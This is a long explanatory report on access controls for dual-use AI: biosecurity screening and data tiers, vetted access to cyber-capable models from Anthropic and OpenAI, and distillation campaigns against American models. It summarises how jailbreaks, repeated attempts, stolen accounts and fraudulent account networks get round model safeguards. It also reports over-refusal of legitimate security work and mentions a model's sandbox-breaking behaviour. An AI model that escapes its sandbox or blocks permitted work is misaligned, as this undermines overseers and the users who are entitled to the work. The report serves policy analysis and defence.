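In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with an AI model that their employer, the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used to look for new drugs. The model normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons.

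The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the result shows how quickly a model can produce candidates, but not how many of them would be as poisonous as predicted or how many a criminal could make.

Urbina and colleagues published a short account of the experiment but withheld the molecules' structures. Chemists could not check the predictions independently, but the main warning did not depend on the structures. Withholding them probably gave limited protection, because the researchers had used public toxicity data and similar software was freely available. A skilled person might be able to produce another list. The researchers acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not remove the knowledge of how to recreate them.

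They suggested that developers release code and data only on request and offer such models through an API, which would let the developers refuse suspicious users.

### AI-designed proteins and controlled access

Companies that make DNA to order often check customers' requests against known dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said in the company's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that his team had asked whether AI could redesign toxic proteins to keep their structure but escape these checks, and the team found that it could. The team worked with makers of screening software on a fix, which went to DNA companies around the world before *Science* published the study in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes DNA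 synthesis as a choke point, because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it.

The repaired software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs that the team considered most likely to work. Publishing every design and the code behind them could have helped people look for the remaining gaps, but other scientists needed some of this material to check the study and improve the software.

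The authors and the journal let the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, decide who gets access. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The data and code fall into several tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

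The Microsoft team, the journal and the body in charge of access agreed on a procedure before publication, which had not happened with the H5N1 papers. As a result, nobody had to find an authority after the conclusions were public. Their task was also easier because the data mainly interested specialists in protein design and screening, whereas the bird flu details were meant to help health officials in many countries.

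The arrangement makes replication harder. Anyone can check an ordinary paper whose data are public, but here an outsider has to persuade a committee first. A scientist at a well-known university will probably find that easier than someone at a small laboratory abroad. American export rules might also apply when unpublished material leaves the United States, whatever the committee decides. Once an approved researcher has a copy, IBBIS depends largely on that person to keep it secret.

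An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the proposed improvements did not completely solve the problem. The expert saw the decision to withhold software, so that others could not develop countermeasures, as further evidence of how weak this kind of screening is. The criticism is fair if screening is meant to be a permanent solution, but a partial fix is still useful while researchers look for a better one.

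The immediate hazard may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins and found that a design with a predicted structure similar to the original's did not necessarily work like the original. They concluded that current tools could not reliably redesign a protein to escape screening and keep its activity, and found that laboratory testing took a lot of time, skill and money. These findings weaken the case for restricting the data for many years, but design tools are improving, and a system that allows later release can be adjusted to new evidence.

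### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from producing dangerous results. This is especially important for models trained on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of possible safeguards, explains that these models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

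Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, is the best-known example of leaving data out of training. Its developers published the weights but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, also left out viral data and found a similar weakness.

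Some of the same researchers tested whether the exclusion would still limit Evo 2 once people had its weights. After they fine-tuned the model on data from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and did better on a test involving variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The fine-tuning restored at least some of the abilities that the exclusion had reduced.

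These tests measured prediction and did not show that the altered model could design a working virus, let alone a dangerous one. They do suggest that excluding data from training, like filtering the training data of general language models, gives limited protection when the model's weights and the missing data are both public.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the most dangerous data before developers can get it. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model would then lack the material needed to retrain it. If this worked, developers could publish more biological models with less risk, so restricting data might reduce the need to restrict weights.

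### Grading data by risk

Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with tighter controls as the expected danger increases.

| Level | Data covered | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | Data showing general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
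| BDL-2 | Data on important traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Data on important traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on human viruses with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs inside it and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems to work with patients' records. If scientists trained a model there on the most hazardous data, they could not take the weights out.

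The rules would cover only newly produced data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them, and scientists would classify their work before collecting data. A committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time, and scientists could appeal its decision. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and some scientists find their decisions arbitrary.

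They also criticise earlier policies that asked scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because the phrase is vague, but their own definitions use it too. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with objective criteria, such as particular virus families and amounts of data. Without those criteria, a laboratory could struggle to tell which level applied.

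The levels also rest on the uncertain assumption that a model needs data on what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough that way, much of the useful data is already public, and the higher levels would protect less than intended.

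To protect public health, the proposal would lift restrictions on a pathogen once it was causing a significant outbreak, so that researchers could share data quickly when doctors needed it most. But Fouchier had argued that his findings could help people prepare vaccines and treatments before a pandemic began. The exemption would come too late for that, so vaccine developers and surveillance laboratories would need fast access before an outbreak.

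Better access systems could also help researchers. EBRC (2026), a memo on biological data policy, says that American data sit in separate systems that work poorly together. It calls for federal infrastructure that would make most data easier to use while protecting sensitive data. Scientists might accept some checks more readily if they got better data in return, but small laboratories would need help with the cost.

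A related proposal would control access to the software itself. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter sets out such a system for NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance (2026)* describes the framework's central principle as matching access to a tool's level of risk. Managed access could cover models that are dangerous even without restricted data, but it works best before anyone publishes the weights.

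These systems all need a reliable way to identify legitimate users. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biological questions, recommends giving verified scientists under institutional oversight some answers that the public does not receive. According to the paper, other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity. An affiliation is imperfect evidence of good intentions, and relying on it could exclude capable independent scientists.

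Other countries would have to adopt similar rules for the grading system to work well. Otherwise, a laboratory abroad could publish data that an American laboratory had to restrict, and developers everywhere could train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues think governments have a common interest in preventing this. Until governments agree on rules, the strongest case is for restricting only a small amount of new and unusually dangerous data, because broader rules would burden many scientists while similar material remained available elsewhere.

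## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: who may use a model's cyber capabilities

A language model can produce new sensitive material on request, unlike the fixed set of protein design files that the Microsoft team's committee controls. The model's developer therefore has to decide who may ask for what. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both set such limits for hacking. They sell their best models to the public with safeguards that block most advanced security work, and they loosen the safeguards for customers they have vetted.

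### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

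Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic's main evidence was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three examples that the makers had already repaired. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, the model combined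 several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

These claims deserve some caution, because a company that sells AI models gains from a reputation for powerful ones. But anyone could examine the repaired flaws, and outside results supported the claims. In May Anthropic reported that Mozilla, while testing the model, had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times more than it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

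Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Anthropic did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, the company released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to everyone. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or the company had become more willing to rely on imperfect ones. The bypass that led to the June licence order suggests the earlier caution was reasonable.

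### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach soon after Anthropic. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model, to verified defenders, according to the software security website AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, a general model it wanted to sell widely.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one level above the limit the company had applied to gpt-oss. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a file. In another test, which supplied known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two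 other flaws that were previously unknown.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the full capabilities first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in a comparison of test scores on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

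Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, so people could not use it even for ordinary programming and science. OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's abilities, so ordinary users lost less, but the public's safety depended much more on the safeguards. Anthropic had made the same tradeoff in June with Fable 5.

### How the safeguards divide one model

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, share one model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Fable's classifiers block requests such as writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) or carrying out a penetration test (an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses). An older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cyber requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Ordinary users therefore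 get replies to these requests from a less capable model.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers while people use it, and looks for misuse afterwards. Some of the classifiers examine the model's internal activity as well as text. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

Removing one layer of safeguards may have little effect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, answered 1.5 per cent of them with all its safeguards on. Daybreak Blue, the first tier for vetted defenders, removes the classifiers around the model, but the figure rose only to 2.0 per cent because the model itself still refused. To get most of these requests answered, OpenAI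 had to change the weights as well as the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained further and offered through the higher Daybreak Red tier, answered 95.0 per cent.

### Vetting, records and withdrawal

Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program in April and reorganised it into three tiers on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier without a new review for current models. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

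| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

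An individual has to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must show that the company has a serious security programme, provide evidence of its members' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Some acts are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

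By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days, and its staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These records help Anthropic catch customers who lied on their applications. They also create another copy of any flaws an honest customer has found in its own software, which would be useful to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records on storage they control, where automated checks would run on them. This reduces the risk from a single large store, but each customer then has to protect its own records.

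### How often the safeguards fail or get in the way

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's fixed set of jailbreaks came from AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier models. If the 91.5 per cent figure comes from similar prompts, attackers who study Astra itself may succeed more often. However, the tests in the system card leave out the production classifiers, so the complete system should be harder to fool than the model alone.

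An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may identify the account after repeated failures. The company runs a separate test that a model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series, and reports that Astra did better on it than earlier models.

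Published figures on wrongly blocked requests are less informative, because most count all blocks without separating out the mistakes. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considered the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If both statements are right and people asked the two models for similar things, roughly 60 of every 100 requests that Fable 5.1 blocked did not need blocking. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had also expected the classifiers on Opus 5, another public model, to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5.

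Defenders had complained about refusals for months. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could also interrupt legitimate work that appeared unrelated to security.

### The same answer for attackers and defenders

Security teams often write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide how urgently to fix it. A criminal can use the same exploit to break in. A classifier that receives only the request may be unable to determine whether it came from a security team or a criminal.

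Developers can still make some decisions by looking at the task. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, describes two categories of blocked activity. Writing ransomware has little defensive value, so Anthropic bans it for everyone. Exploiting a flaw has clear defensive uses, so vetted users can get permission for it.

Anthropic also let the public use Opus 5 to search for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs. This is a sensible compromise, since a programmer normally needs the source code to fix a flaw and attackers often don't have it. The compromise gives less protection to open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

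Before a model helps with penetration tests or exploits, the developer has to judge who is asking and why. Identity is easier to check than purpose. Anthropic can look up a testing firm in a public register, but it would struggle to confirm that a network's owner had agreed to a test. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this vetting to the American rules that require banks to verify their customers. Banks also monitor customers after they open an account, and AI developers keep logs for roughly the same reason.

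Someone who steals an approved user's account bypasses the vetting. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login protection in the higher tiers and will extend some of it to Defense Access on 15 December. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys.

### Keeping a flaw secret until someone repairs it

The security flaws that Mythos and Astra find are sensitive outputs no matter who requested the search, because an attacker who learns of a flaw does not need access to either model to exploit it.

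Security researchers already had a procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately so that they can write a fix, or patch, before the public learns the details. Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing 90 days after discovery. If a patch is ready sooner, it waits about 45 days from the patch so that users can install it. A researcher who found and reported a flaw on 1 March would publish on 30 May if there were no patch, or around 15 May if the maintainers released one on 31 March.

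The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring a report. The delay after a patch matters because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Capable models speed up this comparison, so users have less time to update safely.

To prove in April that it had found many more flaws than it could describe, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for some of them. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the document changes the string, and nobody can practically recover the document from the string. When Anthropic later publishes its report on a flaw, anyone can run the same function on it and check that the result matches the string from April.

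A match shows only that Anthropic had written that exact report by then, and readers can't judge whether the flaw was real or serious until they see the report. The hash can also leak information if the hidden text is short enough to guess, so people usually add random characters to the text before hashing it.

### More findings than maintainers can handle

By late May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those from its disclosure dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted on a security mailing list.

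| Stage, May 2026 | All severities | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model estimated it had found | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 75 |

The model's estimates were fairly good. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the reported flaws it had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, though only 62 per cent were as serious as it had rated them. VulnCheck, which analyses data on software flaws, also found a gap between Claude's severity ratings and those of maintainers.

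The number of patches is small partly because most of the 90-day periods had not ended. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. They were already dealing with many poor reports written with AI, and the serious flaws Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch. A small project that could patch only one at a time would repair about six in 90 days.

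If a project receives 20 such reports and 14 of the flaws remain unfixed when publication is due, publishing on schedule puts users at risk, but waiting leaves them unaware of the danger. Slowing the reports is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. In May Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. VulnCheck counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

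OpenAI has a similar project, Patch the Planet, founded with the security company Trail of Bits. According to ITPro, early participants included Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. An August count by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, and proposed fixes for another 213 were pending. The total includes reports that reviewers later closed, so some of the rest needed no fix.

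Some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). This is the largest published number, but it is the least useful for judging safety because Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

### Who gets the head start

Restricted access is meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic expects other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and open-weight developers may follow. A few months of restricted access can do lasting good if defenders use the time to fix the flaws they find.

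This has worked best for organisations that can repair their own code. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, who gain less from another list of flaws. When Glasswing began, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Free use can help maintainers write patches as well as find flaws, but more funding for their time would probably have improved security more by May, when repairs were the bottleneck.

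The companies also decide which defenders get the advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in an industry where firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Both companies also have a commercial interest. OpenAI sees sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sells a scanner, Claude Security, that lets its enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. Competing security firms need Anthropic's approval for each product they build on the programme's models, and they cannot yet offer one that lets customers write their own prompts. This limit has a safety reason, because Anthropic has not vetted those customers, but it also protects Anthropic's own product.

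Small defenders have a better chance of using a model's cyber capabilities than they did in April. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. Red Team Access is harder to get. It is closed to individuals, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates in offensive security.

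Foreign organisations face a less predictable test. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, so Anthropic does not exclude them as a group. But in an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could force the organisation to share its access, so an honest security team could be rejected because of its country's laws. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wanted this tier to test its own grid might therefore need American officials' approval and have to tell them about work it would rather keep private.

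Some control over access is unavoidable while the same capability helps both attackers and defenders, and a government would not necessarily exercise it more fairly. The June order excluded people by nationality alone, whereas Anthropic at least considers what an applicant does. A better arrangement would leave daily decisions to the developers, who can see how customers use the models, and have an independent body set the criteria and hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. The body would need many more staff than the committee that handles the protein data, because security teams need an answer within days and thousands of them may apply.

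## Distillation of American models: outputs used to train competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI vet people who want help writing exploits because a single exploit can do serious harm. Both companies will sell a harmless answer about spreadsheets to almost anyone, but a competitor that collects millions of such answers can train its own model on them. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this secretly and on a huge scale. The developers have responded by imposing bans, checking identities and hiding their models' reasoning, and some members of Congress want to add sanctions.

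### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers and discards bad ones, such as code that fails when run. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time. If the teacher's next word was "therefore" and the student gave that word a probability of 10 per cent, training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. After enough examples, the student also answers new questions more like the teacher does.

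In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They used the examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

In a more precise version of the technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that API customers cannot do this and must work from the text alone, because providers do not give them the necessary information.

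The teacher's reasoning usually teaches a student model more than its final answers do. Suppose the question is how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer, 60, teaches the student very little. The steps show it how to add the 50 multiples of 2 to the 20 multiples of 5 and subtract the 10 numbers counted twice, a method it can use on other problems. Reasoning records can also show how a model uses a tool or corrects a mistake, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* noted.

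A competitor can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek had Claude do this against set criteria, which would let DeepSeek reward its own model for good answers.

The student does not become a copy of the teacher. It never receives the teacher's weights, and its developer still needs computing power to train it. The best models also learn from their own attempts through large-scale reinforcement learning, and Interconnects points out that another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. Training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse.

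The teacher's safeguards do not transfer either, though the student's developer can build its own. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that its own research found distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, blocking dangerous answers will not stop a competitor from using harmless answers to train a dangerous model.

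### What the developers allege

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of bypassing API restrictions to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this when *Nature* published its paper on R1 that September. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the underlying model had trained on web pages that could include text from other AI systems.

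In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September Anthropic said it had since found campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Some were much larger, as these figures from Anthropic show.

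| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It said that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days and showed its users Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. Requests that Chinese developers sent to Claude reportedly included customers' names, email addresses and company data. If this is true, the companies wronged their own customers.

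### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has lobbied for tougher rules on Chinese AI. It says it identified those companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account information and other technical evidence, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Outsiders cannot check these claims without Anthropic's records.

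The US government supports the accusations but has published little of its evidence. In an April 2026 memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said it had information that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. In July the office's director said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for distilling American models, according to a press release from the House Homeland Security Committee.

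On 20 November the Republican chairmen of that committee and the House's China committee published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts. But the committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (maker of the Cursor programming tool), which use Chinese models rather than train them. The committees also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings, so the public cannot tell how much of the case is independent of the companies making the accusations.

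The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It reported in November that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use and that companies had built software to automate it. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

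The documents confirm that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models. As Reuters described them, they do not confirm the fraud, because researchers who publish their methods are not hiding them. Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

Chinese officials told US officials in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's claims.

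People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms.

According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February figures would make a negligible difference to its next model. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which was enough to help noticeably with the later stages of training. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage. The later figures make distillation harder to dismiss as unimportant. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, though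 not all of that would have become training data, because Alibaba also used Claude for other work, such as building its training systems.

### How developers try to stop it

OpenAI's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. These rules give the companies grounds to close accounts that break them, but the companies must first identify those accounts.

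Anthropic also refuses to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but many people in China use its models anyway. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose customers include students, professors and programmers, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. The ban may therefore make distillation easier in one respect, by sending ordinary users to these resellers. Uren thought the June licence order on Fable 5 would probably have stopped distillation of that model, but only because it stopped everyone from using it.

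When Anthropic suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. It also looks for unusual patterns across accounts. In one typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. An honest customer might send the same request, but the prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

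Developers also hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most valuable material for training a competitor. OpenAI does not show it to customers, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Anthropic provides a summary of Claude's, so customers can see roughly how Claude reached an answer, but the summary is less useful for training.

Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. The measures limit where a model's protected reasoning can be reused, block requests that try to extract it and shut down networks of false accounts faster. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its filters wrongly blocked less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests.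 At that rate, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them.

The protection burdens some honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. Some programmers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic has also given up paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

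The reported reduction comes from Anthropic's own measurements of reasoning tokens on its service, and the company does not know how long it will last. If a campaign like Alibaba's shrank by 90 per cent, it would still involve about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three campaigns Anthropic described in February combined.

Competitors who are blocked from distilling one model can also switch to another. Anthropic said Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A developer therefore has to protect its old models as well as its new ones, and its safeguards are less effective against distillation if other developers protect their models poorly.

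American companies have started sharing information about these campaigns, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommends official guidance like the 2014 statement in which American regulators reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would be an easy improvement, provided it covered technical warnings and not prices or business plans.

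Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests the controls are working. On 26 November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had released GLM-5.4 three days earlier, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress.

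### What the law can do

A breach of the terms of service is a breach of contract, so a developer could sue. But it would have to prove who was behind the false accounts and then collect damages from a company that may have few assets in the United States. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it may have obtained them without agreeing to Anthropic's terms.

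American trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that any customer can buy are unlikely to qualify, and the law allows reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because the developer withholds it from everyone. The law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, which could cover someone who used a false identity to extract it.

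Copyright is probably the weakest option. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author, so Anthropic probably has no copyright to enforce in text that Claude writes by itself. A customer may own the copyright in a long prompt, but that does not help Anthropic.

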